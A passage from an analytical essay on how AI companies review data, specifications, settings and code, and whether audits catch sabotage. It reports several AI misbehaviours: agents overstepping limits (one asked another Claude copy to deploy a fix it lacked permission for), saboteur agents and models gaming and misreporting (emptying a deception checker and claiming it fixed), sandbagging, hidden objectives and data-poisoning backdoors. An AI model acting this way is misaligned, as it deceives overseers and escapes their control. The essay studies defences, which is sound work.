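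The record still puts some limit on what has happened, because sabotage that ruined a flagship product for weeks would be hard to conceal from customers, investors and hundreds of employees. Undisclosed cases are much easier to imagine in research projects, or where the changes made a model only slightly worse.

Another possible explanation for the lack of cases where harmful changes were hidden in a diff is less reassuring: saboteurs have easier options. Someone who can edit a live prompt without approval, or change the software on a training machine, doesn't need to get anything past a reviewer. As long as those options exist, saboteurs will tend to use them, and the public cases will be better evidence of how well companies control access than of how well their reviewers catch harmful changes.

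## Can data, specifications and settings be reviewed like code?

Much of what determines a model's behaviour isn't code, so even an AI company that required review of every change would need methods other than reading the changes. A training set is too large for anyone to read in full. Reviewers can read a specification, but its effect on the model is hard to predict. A setting may be a single number, and its new value may look as reasonable as the old one. Other methods seem to work fairly well for settings and least well for data.

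### What reviewers of training data look at

Reviewers can look at where the data came from, the filters that cleaned it, summary statistics and a sample of the documents, instead of reading every document.

A reviewer can easily ask who supplied a new dataset and why the model needs it. IAPS recommends recording the address and download time of each web page and, for synthetic data (text written by an AI model), which model wrote each item. It also recommends logging every step that altered the data, so that investigators can later find where a bad document came in.

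Filters are programs that remove spam, duplicates and suspicious text, so reviewers can read changes to them like any other code. IAPS suggests that more than one person approve each change to a filter, and that companies plant known bad samples to check that the filter still removes them. Passing this test shows only that the filter removes samples like the planted ones.

Summary statistics include the number of documents from each source, their average length and the share that each filter removed. They are good at exposing large faults. A before-and-after count would have caught the SmolLM3 bug that deleted system messages. But a few hundred bad documents among millions would hardly change these figures.

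### How much a sample can find

Suppose a fraction f of the documents is bad and a reviewer reads n of them, chosen at random. Each has a 1 − f chance of being fine, so the chance that at least one of the n is bad is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If one document in a hundred is bad, a reviewer who reads 299 has a 95% chance of reading at least one bad document, however large the dataset is.

But much smaller fractions can do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many malicious documents it takes to give a model a backdoor. The study was by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They found that 100 documents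 were not enough but 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The last row of the table is based on that figure and on the assumption that clean documents are about as long as the bad ones.

| Share of documents that are bad | Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
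|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 30,000 |
| 1.6 in a million | 0.16% | about 1.9 million |

At a minute per document, one person would need more than 15 years of full-time work to read 1.9 million documents. The reader also has to recognise the bad documents, and someone who recognises only half of them needs a sample twice as large.

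A high percentage of clean documents can therefore be falsely reassuring. Assuming the same document length, the largest models' training set would contain about 155 million documents. If 99.999% of them were clean, about 1,550 would still be bad, six times the number needed in the study.

Reviewers are much more likely to find bad documents if they know which documents are new. If all 250 bad documents arrived in a batch of one million, reading a random sample of about 12,000 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one in the sample. That would take one person about five weeks, which a company might accept for a batch it had reason to worry about. But identifying the new documents requires an exact record of what the dataset contained before and after the change. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note by the think tank Forethought,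 proposes tracking all training data in a tamper-proof way, so that nobody can add documents without reviewers being able to examine them.

Programs can check every document, but they make mistakes too. A filter that removes 99.9% of bad documents would still let through 250 of an attacker's 250,000. IAPS does a similar calculation and concludes that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough to compromise a model. That seems a little too pessimistic, because the filter forces the attacker to produce a thousand times as many documents, and 250,000 from one source might show up in the summary statistics.

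False alarms are a harder problem. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the clean documents in a set of 155 million, it would flag about 1.55 million of them. Even if it caught all 250 bad ones, only about one flagged document in 6,200 would be bad. People couldn't check that many documents by hand, so the company would probably delete them all, which would make the model somewhat less capable.

### How far the 250-document result goes

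Souly and colleagues studied a low-stakes backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a particular phrase. Anthropic says it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that defenders have some advantage, because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. That argument is reasonable for an outsider who posts text on the web, but weaker for an insider, who may know how the company inspects its data.

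The researchers also didn't test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that a harmful behaviour learned from early training data can survive clean later training, though far more weakly when the poisoned share of the data is very low. They urge developers to treat the origin of their data as a security matter.

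### Traits that readers can't find in the text

Sampling works only if a careful reader would recognise a bad document, which isn't the case for some synthetic data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed that a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits, even when the output seems unrelated to them. They call this "subliminal learning" and first reported it in 2025.

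In one experiment, after training on lists of numbers from a model that favoured owls, a second model named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before. A model trained on numbers from one that tended to give harmful answers gave such answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from well-behaved models.

The researchers looked for traces of the traits in the data by reading the most common outputs, asking an AI judge to classify the data, and putting examples in a model's prompt to see whether its preferences shifted. None of these methods reliably found any. A reviewer who read the whole dataset would presumably do no better, so the sampling formula does not help here.

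The effect appeared only when the two models started from the same base model or from closely matched ones. It can therefore help a reviewer to know which model wrote the data and whether it is related to the one in training. They will often be related, because AI companies routinely train models on the output of their predecessors. In that case the company needs to examine the model that wrote the data as well as the data itself. Cloud and colleagues likewise call for safety evaluations to look at the origins of data and models.

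Later studies disagree about how dangerous this is in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depended on LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights, and it usually faded when the model's standing instructions changed. One model named wolves in 50% of its answers under the instructions it had trained with, but in only 13% with no instructions, close to its starting rate of 9%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as brittle.

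Nief and colleagues worked with small, openly available models. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect most consistently in OpenAI's models, which they trained through a company service whose method isn't public. So the newer result suggests that an accident is less likely in a company's main training runs, but doesn't rule one out.

However, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports the same effect with ordinary paraphrased sentences, including sentences that contradicted the trait. It concludes that filtering by content is probably not enough, but recording where the data came from and testing the model that wrote it may still work. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait passed along a chain of models fades slowly but remains present. A record of origin may therefore need to go back several models.

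IAPS knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning in a dataset. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that examines trained models' weights instead. It trains separate copies of the same base model on different datasets from one suspect model. The copies learn different skills depending on the dataset, but a hidden trait should change every copy's weights in nearly the same way. The method looks for the most consistent change by discounting changes that vary a lot between copies.

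The researchers then exaggerate that change. In their tests, this made the model mention its hidden favourite animal in answers on unrelated subjects. They could also remove the change with almost no loss of task performance. The method is promising because the reviewer doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. But it always returns some result, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person has to judge what the result means. The tests covered only animal preferences. A company would also have to pay for the extra training.

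### Specifications anyone can read

Unlike training data, a specification is easy to read in full, but each sentence affects the model only through training and may influence answers in situations its author never considered.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's specification "an interface, not an implementation", and gives several reasons why OpenAI's models don't fully follow it. Training may lag behind the latest text or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. No training can cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere. A reviewer can therefore judge whether an edit describes behaviour the company should want, but has much less basis for predicting whether the model will behave that way.

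Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of people have written parts of it, and a group from across the company approves the final text. That is far more scrutiny than most code gets at Google, where a single reader approves it, so an openly harmful sentence should be very hard to get through. A reasonable-looking sentence with an unexpected effect is more likely to pass, whether or not its author intended that effect.

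A small edit to the Model Spec can change how a model applies many other rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in September 2025 the company renamed the highest level of authority from "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above the "System" level, which had previously ranked equally with it. These levels decide which instruction a model follows when two conflict. In October 2025 OpenAI added that models may sometimes treat the output of a tool, such as a program the model has run, as having implied authority. A reviewer would understand this addition immediately but would not know how well a model would recognise when to apply it.

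### What outsiders can check

OpenAI keeps the source text of the Model Spec in a public GitHub repository. The company's announcements only summarize changes to it. The August 2026 announcement lists the main changes and then mentions "a few other small changes and copy edits". An outsider can use the repository to compare the old and new versions of the spec and decide whether those changes are small.

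The comparison doesn't show how OpenAI used the text. Outsiders can't confirm which version a particular model trained on, or how much weight the training gave to any one sentence. OpenAI also says the document leaves out some internal policy distinctions and usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present. So if a model breaks a published rule, outsiders can't tell from the text alone whether the cause was a delay, a mistake in training or deliberate tampering.

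Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is harder to review line by line. It replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Almost everything changed at once, so a diff against the earlier document would be of little use. Future edits may also be difficult to judge, because changing an explanation could slightly alter many decisions, which is harder to test than a changed rule.

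Testing a model's behaviour before and after an edit is the closest equivalent to running a changed program. OpenAI publishes a set of test scenarios intended to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. Outsiders can run these tests without access to the training. A few examples per statement should reveal a broad change in behaviour but could easily miss one confined to unusual situations.

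System prompts are easier to test than specifications because a new prompt takes effect without retraining. The review could have included the line-by-line test that exposed Anthropic's instructions about wordiness, although this takes time and works only if reviewers choose tests whose results the change would affect.

Outsiders can't always see the wording of a prompt. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after an unauthorised change. But when OpenAI changed a ChatGPT model's default personality through its system prompt in January 2026, it wrote in its notice only that the model would be more conversational and better at adapting its tone. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, but readers can't check that promise from a notice like this.

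### Why a single number can matter so much

A single setting can affect every document in a training run or every answer a model gives, while a thousand new lines of code may only produce a chart that one team looks at once a month. For example, Hugging Face's trial mix gave mathematics a weight of 0.1. In a run of 11 trillion tokens with that mix, mistyping this as 0.01 would replace nearly a trillion tokens of mathematics with web pages and code.

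The reviewer would see one extra zero, and reading it more carefully wouldn't help much. They need to know what the value was for, what else depends on it and what happened when someone last changed it.

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind with the settings that control how long a ChatGPT model thinks before it answers. On January 10, 2026, it lowered the "Standard" and "Light" levels because users preferred faster replies, but it also unintentionally lowered the "Extended" level, which is meant for harder questions. It restored the "Extended" level on February 4, 25 days later.

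### Limits, owners and staged release

A range check is a program that rejects any value outside agreed limits. It runs instantly and checks the last value as reliably as the first. Related checks can compare settings with each other. One that required the weights in a data mix to add up to 1 would have caught the extra zero. The main weakness of a range check is that a harmful value can lie within the limits, and OpenAI's lower Extended level may well have been within them. A better check for that case would have listed every value the update changed and compared the list with the changes the update's author said they intended.

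A named owner has knowledge that a reviewer can't get from the number alone. If one person or team is responsible for the Extended level, any change to it should go to them, even when it is part of an update to something else. The owner can ask for a reason and for the results of a trial. This works only if there are few enough important settings for their owners to take each request seriously. A second person also needs to approve the owner's own changes, since the owner could be the insider.

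In a staged release, the company applies a change to a small share of users first and compares their results with everyone else's. For a training setting, the equivalent is a short run on a small model. Both methods let the company measure a setting's effect rather than rely on a reviewer's guess. The company can also undo most changes to settings quickly, which makes early detection especially valuable.

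Monitoring can shorten the time a harmful update stays in use. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini, one of its smaller models, less than a week after releasing it because automated tools had detected a rise in the number of responses flagged for their content. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, so a reviewer focused on length might not have thought to check for a rise in flagged content.

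Monitoring helps only if it measures the right thing. Reducing thinking time makes answers faster, so a dashboard that tracked only speed would have shown OpenAI's mistake as an improvement. Monitoring can also miss a problem that affects few users. One of Anthropic's 2025 faults sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers for weeks before a routine change made it much worse.

All these checks cover only changes that go through the normal process. According to the note from Forethought, leading AI companies probably don't yet reliably stop someone from replacing a widely used model with one that has different weights or a different prompt. IAPS recommends regularly comparing a checksum of the model in service with that of the approved version, much as BitMover compared copies of Linux every night. This would be even easier for prompts and settings, which are small enough to check every few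 minutes.

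## Does review still work when AI writes and reviews most of the code?

AI reviewers can read every change to a company's code, which engineers at the most automated companies no longer have time to do. They catch many honest mistakes, including some that skilled people missed. There is far less evidence that they catch sabotage, and a warning from an AI monitor helps only if someone acts on it. In the first large experiment of its kind, more than half of the developers who received a correct warning accepted the harmful code anyway.

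### How much there is to read

Anthropic reported in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to its code in September. Engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which cites an amended version of the filing.

Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024. Forty-five times that is 4,500 lines, and a colleague reading 400 lines an hour would need more than 11 hours to read one day's work.

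The jump from eight times as much code to 45 times in one quarter may come partly from a broader count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* covers only code merged into the shared codebase. Claude wrote more than 80% of that code in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter as in 2024. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leadership already put Claude's share above 90% if scripts and experimental code were included. Anthropic warns that even the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain, because lines measure quantity and not quality. But quantity matters for review, because someone has to read the lines.

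Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers still approved that code.

Most companies have seen a much smaller increase in output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses activity records from 718 companies to compare those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. These figures suggest that the average pull request grew by only about 6%, so reviewers mostly face more changes rather than longer ones. Reviews took more time, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. The researchers found no clear increase in finished software,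 which they attribute to a bottleneck in code review.

Their data end in March 2026, when agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests on GitHub. By September the share had passed 40%, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents started about 110 million pull requests that month, roughly six times as many as in March. If those numbers are right, total pull requests must have at least roughly doubled in six months.

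### Five hours with a sabotaging agent

*Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) tested whether developers would notice sabotage by an AI agent they were working with. More than 100 participants each spent about five hours on a programming project with one of four leading models. The researchers had secretly given the agent a harmful side task. Ninety-four percent of the developers failed to detect the sabotage.

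*RDEL #155*, a Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter that summarizes the study, gives the numbers behind that percentage. The study involved 107 developers, and in 83 of the 88 sessions without a monitor, the harmful code ended up in the project. About 70% of the participants had more than three years' experience, and 86% reported a security-related background.

The researchers say participants missed the sabotage because they barely reviewed the code, believed the agent's plausible explanations, and trusted agents too much. One participant said, "I'm always used to clicking approve directly." Participants seem to have judged the agent by whether its code passed the tests. Their average trust in coding agents, on a five-point scale, rose from 3.52 to 3.71 during the session with the sabotaging agent, then fell to 2.98 when the researchers told them about the sabotage. The developers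 who caught it had started with less trust, but there were only 11 of them.

In one version of the experiment, a second, cheaper AI model monitored the agent and warned the developer about suspicious code. It flagged the sabotage in 16 of 19 sessions. Nine of the 16 developers who received a clear and correct warning accepted the code anyway, which is the study's widely quoted 56%. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

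The warning also helped more than the 56% suggests. Without a monitor, developers kept the harmful code out in five of 88 sessions (6%). With a clear warning, they kept it out in seven of 16 (44%). Six of the nine who went ahead despite the warning had done very little code review.

The 94% isn't a miss rate for code review in general, because these developers were approving work they had asked for in the middle of a long task, which made them more like authors than independent reviewers. The program was also built for a study, so they had less reason to worry about the consequences than at work. The study covers one project, one kind of attack and one simple monitor. It doesn't show how often agents sabotage anything without being told to, because the researchers had set the harmful task, and two of the four models refused when the request was openly malicious.

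Still, developers now commonly approve an agent's work step by step. If a company counts that approval as its review, the study is a fair test of it, and the result is very poor.

### What an AI reviewer does

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change and comments on it. Early versions saw only the diff and perhaps a few surrounding lines. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer at OpenAI that can also search the whole repository and run the code. With this access, the model found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

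Access to the repository matters because a line can look right in the diff but be wrong given the rest of the program, like the faulty seed line in SmolLM3's training code.

Anthropic's code review tool uses several agents that look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and then rank what remains by severity. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) puts the average review at about 20 minutes and $15 to $25. At $20 each, reviewing 10,000 changes a week would cost about $10 million a year, which is a lot for most software companies but not for a leading AI laboratory.

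A reviewer that comments on everything soon annoys people into ignoring it. Trębacz and colleagues therefore chose to miss some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They want each comment to have a high expected benefit, which they calculate like this:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose a comment has a 50% chance of being right about a bug that would waste four hours. It takes 20 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes through lost concentration and goodwill. The expected benefit is 120 − 20 − 10, or 90 minutes, so the comment is worth making. Even a correct remark about a spelling mistake in someone's private notes would probably have a negative expected benefit.

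### Why checking can cost less than writing

Showing that a change is wrong may take only one good guess and a test, while writing a correct change often means trying several approaches. A reviewer who suspects that a program fails on an empty file can run it on one without knowing how to write the program.

Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer different amounts of computation and counted how many known bugs it found. With a small fraction of the computation the writing model had used, it still found a large share of the serious bugs. As the budget shrank, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. An earlier AI reviewer had flagged all of the known bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test couldn't measure how well the reviewer finds bugs that such models tend to miss.

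The argument that checking code takes less work than writing it is weaker when the author means harm. Although one failed test proves that a change is faulty, reviewers can't prove it harmless with any single test. They can find many accidental bugs with a quick search because nobody chose where to put them. A saboteur can pick a flaw that takes a lot of work to find, as the winner of the 2022 Solidity contest did, so checking the code may take more work than writing it.

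### What the companies' figures measure

OpenAI's reviewer examines every pull request inside the company. When it comments, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases. The figure is 46% for pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent and 53% for those written by people.

These percentages measure how useful the reviewer's comments are, not how many bugs it misses. A reviewer could score 100% by commenting on one obvious bug and missing all the others. An ignored comment may also be correct. In a talk with the same title as the OpenAI article, Trębacz (2025) recalls dismissing some of the reviewer's comments, then realizing after an hour of investigation that they were right.

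At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI review tool, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Again, these figures don't measure what the tool misses. Anthropic got better evidence of that by running an AI reviewer on past changes to its code. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. That is a real gain, because those bugs had already got past the company's engineers and tests, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them.

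Both companies sell AI review, so their results call for some caution, as Smart Bear's study at Cisco did. But independent companies report good results too. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%, according to Clinton in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, though other improvements at Intercom may have contributed.

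AI reviewers don't get tired, which should help most with long changes, but Anthropic's figures don't clearly show this benefit. Its review tool finds an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those of fewer than 50. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per thousand lines in the large changes and more than ten in the small ones. Cisco's reviewers also found fewer defects per line in large changes. Long changes may contain more repetitive code with little wrong in it, or the model may read them less thoroughly. The averages are consistent with either explanation.

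### Sending people to the riskiest changes

AI can also help decide which changes people should read closely. Meta trained a language model on its own past code changes to estimate how likely a new change is to cause an incident. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) reports two randomised trials of a system that uses this score.

The first trial covered 15,794 changes that the model had placed in the riskiest 5%. About half went through normal review. For the rest, the system added a reviewer and warned the author if they tried to merge the change without dealing with the risk. The author could override the warning by giving a reason.

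Authors in the second group abandoned 13% more of their changes. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and the number of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by nearly 10%. The time from publishing a change to merging it rose by less than half a percent. But the time reviewers spent actively reading rose by only about 1%, so the additional reviewer added little reading.

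Engineers complained that Meta's system for choosing reviewers often picked the wrong person. Meta built a better one and compared the two on 5,372 changes. With the new system, the recommended reviewers commented about 10% more and approved about 8% more changes, and reading time rose 11%.

These results are useful, and randomised trials are rare in this field. But the reported measures don't include the number of incidents that followed. One of the main measures was the risk score, which code authors could see and had a reason to lower.

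The system is also designed for honest authors. Its model learned from changes that caused incidents, and few if any of those would have been deliberate. The first trial left out configuration changes, although a single setting can do great damage in an AI pipeline. In the data used to train the new recommender, 55% of the weight went to how much a reviewer had worked with the author, and 25% to experience with the files. That makes sense for catching mistakes, because a close colleague understands what the author is trying to do, but that colleague may also be especially unlikely to suspect the author of sabotage.

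A laboratory worried about insiders could keep the risk score but hide it from the author. Instead of letting the author override the warning, it could choose a reviewer from another team and require that person's approval.

### Mistakes and malice

Like a human reviewer, an AI reviewer can stop sabotage that it mistakes for an ordinary bug. The weakness is that the author may be free to ignore its comment, as at OpenAI, where authors leave the code unchanged almost half the time. Honest authors usually do this because they judge that the comment isn't worth the trouble, so a saboteur who ignored the one comment that mattered wouldn't seem unusual. A comment about a possible security flaw should therefore also go to someone other than the author, and that person should decide when to close it.

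The available tests mostly measure how well AI reviewers find honest mistakes. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes GitHub's benchmark, which uses representative pull requests, and these contain hardly any sabotage. Anthropic's security staff do try to get malicious changes past each new AI reviewer, and people have to approve the reviewer's comments until the staff trust it. Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, doesn't say how many of the malicious changes the reviewers caught, a number that would be more useful here than any of the published ones.

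### A hundred false alarms a week

Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 changes a week, one of them malicious, and its AI reviewer flags 90% of malicious changes and 1% of harmless ones. In an average week, the reviewer would raise 0.9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so any given alarm would have less than a 1% chance of being real.

The outcome depends mainly on the false-alarm rate:

| Harmless changes wrongly flagged | False alarms a week | False alarms for each malicious change caught |
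|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 111 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.1 |

One malicious change a week is surely far more than a real company would see. If there were one a year, the last column would be 52 times as large, and the 1% reviewer would raise nearly 5,800 false alarms for each real catch. Improving detection from 90% to 100% would make little difference, reducing that number only to 5,200.

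At 20 minutes each, checking 100 alarms takes about 33 hours, or one person's working week, which a laboratory could easily pay for. OpenAI's formula also supports investigating alarms that are unlikely to be real if the harm would be large enough. If checking an alarm had a 1% chance of preventing damage worth 1,000 hours of work, it would take 20 minutes and save ten hours on average.

The same formula shows why one reviewer can't easily serve developers and look for sabotage. Developers would stop reading comments that were wrong 99% of the time, so a reviewer meant for them has to stay silent about weak suspicions. A reviewer looking for sabotage should report those suspicions to security staff who expect most to be false. Trębacz and colleagues similarly distinguish the reviewer they give to developers from the automated checks they use when training models, where oversensitivity is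 acceptable.

Security staff may miss real alarms after months of false ones, so they too would need occasional harmless test changes to stay in practice.

### When someone dismisses the warning

In the developer study, the monitor could only warn participants, but just 9% of them preferred that design. About 70% wanted the monitor to propose a fix and wait for approval, and 19% wanted it to remove the harmful code and tell them afterwards.

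A monitor that blocks code would have stopped the nine developers who ignored a correct warning. It would also block every harmless change it flagged. With 100 false alarms a week spread over a thousand engineers, each engineer would have a harmless change blocked about once every ten weeks, which would probably be tolerable if someone released the change promptly. At Anthropic's rate of growth, there could soon be so many changes that even a 1% error rate would be intolerable.

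A proposed fix takes less effort to accept, but developers might approve it without reading it, as they did with the original code. A short explanation of what the code does and why that is unexpected would probably give them a better reason to look than a general security warning, though the study didn't compare the two.

### One model checking itself

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might learn to get around its own checks. Even if it doesn't learn to do this, it may write a dangerous construct and then approve it because it doesn't know the construct is dangerous.

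The company's evidence is mixed. Code authors acted on comments about AI-written code nearly as often as on comments about human-written code, which the company takes as a sign that the reviewer remains effective. However, at every budget, the reviewer found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code. Both results concern accidental bugs. A model that deliberately planted a flaw might also recognise it during review and say nothing, and neither measurement would reveal that.

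Clinton says Anthropic's review agents "do not share biases and blindspots" because each has a narrow focus. Separate instructions should help each agent focus on its task, and they make it harder for one misled agent to affect the rest. But agents that run on the same model have the same knowledge gaps, so the claim seems too strong. A second reviewer, human or AI, adds little if it misses the same things as the first.

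A reviewer model from another company should be less likely to share the author model's blind spots, although models trained on similar text may still have some in common. Conventional analysis tools, which apply fixed rules, fail in different ways from language models, and Anthropic runs them as well. The monitor in the developer study was a cheaper model than the agents it watched and still flagged 84% of the sabotage. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to be as capable as the author to be useful, although that result covers only one kind of attack.

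### What people still read

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that its review tool would not approve pull requests and that approval was "still a human call". Clinton describes a different arrangement, in which the company sorts its code by risk and keeps human review for critical or regulated parts. Claude reviews and merges much of the rest, and people later check a sample of its approvals, weighted toward riskier changes.

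Having people reread a sample of approvals is a reasonable way to use scarce attention, but it gives limited protection against a single malicious change. If people reread 5% of approvals at random, they have a 5% chance of rereading that one. Sampling risky-looking changes more often improves the odds only if the sabotage looks risky. Sampling is better for detecting that a reviewer has become unreliable, because an unreliable reviewer affects many approvals.

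Human approval did stop one unexpected action at Anthropic. The company uses an agent to investigate faults, and deliberately gave it no power to change the running software. After a model upgrade, the agent contacted another copy of Claude through the company's chat system, on its own initiative. It asked that copy, which could write code, to deploy a fix. A person caught the attempt at review. There is no sign that the fix was harmful, but the agent had found a way around a restriction that the company had thought secure. Clinton's lesson was to limit what each agent can reach, including other agents, rather than rely on the instructions it is given.

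## Would tests of the finished model reveal a harmful change?

Testers can observe the effects of a change that reviewers have to predict. Sabotage that harms a model's users must alter the model's behaviour at some point, even if the diff looked innocent. A company could therefore test the finished model and worry less about who edited which line. One round of tests covers every change that went into the model, including those that nobody reviewed, such as the altered library on a training machine at ByteDance.

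Tests of the finished model are good at catching damage that affects ordinary use, but hidden behaviour is much harder to find. An auditor has caught saboteur models that made no attempt to hide. When researchers trained models to keep a behaviour secret, the best tools found it in only about six out of ten attempts.

### Lost ability

AI companies test each new model on standard skills such as mathematics and programming. A change that makes the model much worse should lower its scores, as the seed fault in SmolLM3 eventually did. Small losses are harder to notice because nobody knows what the model would have scored without the sabotage. If a company expects a five-point gain over its previous model and gets four, it probably won't look for a cause.

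Standard tests also rely on the model doing its best. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could tell when a model wasn't. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability during tests. A second team had the models' weights but no training records, and 160 person-hours to work out which models were underperforming. It classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and called one of the underperformers "the only model that should be deployed". After it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

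Training did help in another way, because a single worked example from a test was enough to restore the underperforming models' full performance. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had held anything back. The training is still useful to a company that only wants to recover the lost ability.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model that it had trained to have a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tried to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly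 share, such as including chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

Three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the think tank FAI, report that the auditors succeeded only with access to the model's weights and training data.

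That team could have noticed the model adding chocolate to odd recipes. But many explanations would fit this behaviour, and the model had learned not to give the right one. A team with the training data could search it for the behaviour and find the documents that explained it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on the training data.

It's less clear how much access to the weights helped. It let auditors use tools that break a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts. When AI agents later repeated the exercise, one such tool helped only if its makers had trained it on the same incriminating documents, so it may have worked partly as another way of searching the data.

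The agents did worse than the human teams. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. The agents tended to stick to their first theory. In a later version of the exercise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave some agents only the early training data, which contained the incriminating documents, and gave others the later data as well. The agents with only the early data did better, because those with all the data mostly assumed that the problem had started late in training and searched there.

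Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the target from an openly available model. After they trained it to resist questioning, it almost never revealed its objective, even when the questioner already knew it. They also found an internal signal that was active when the model acted on its odd preferences, but they weren't sure it would have led a team to the objective.

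### Three saboteurs that didn't hide

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the checks that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditing agent generated about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 starting instructions. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to study the results.

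The researcher classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. Some of the evidence was blatant. One saboteur was asked to repair a crashing program that checked AI output for signs of deception. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the program was fixed.

Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It recorded clear evidence against the other two but left it out of its overall summary. Their average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models, which were also somewhat erratic. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

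Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to conceal themselves, and one saboteur stated its goal in reasoning that the auditor could read. The result therefore suggests that Anthropic would notice a crude saboteur, but it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic would notice a careful one. The researchers expect a model that does only slightly poor work to be much harder to catch, because each instance looks like an honest mistake. Auditors would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which Anthropic's automated agents had not yet done effectively.

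### Models trained not to confess

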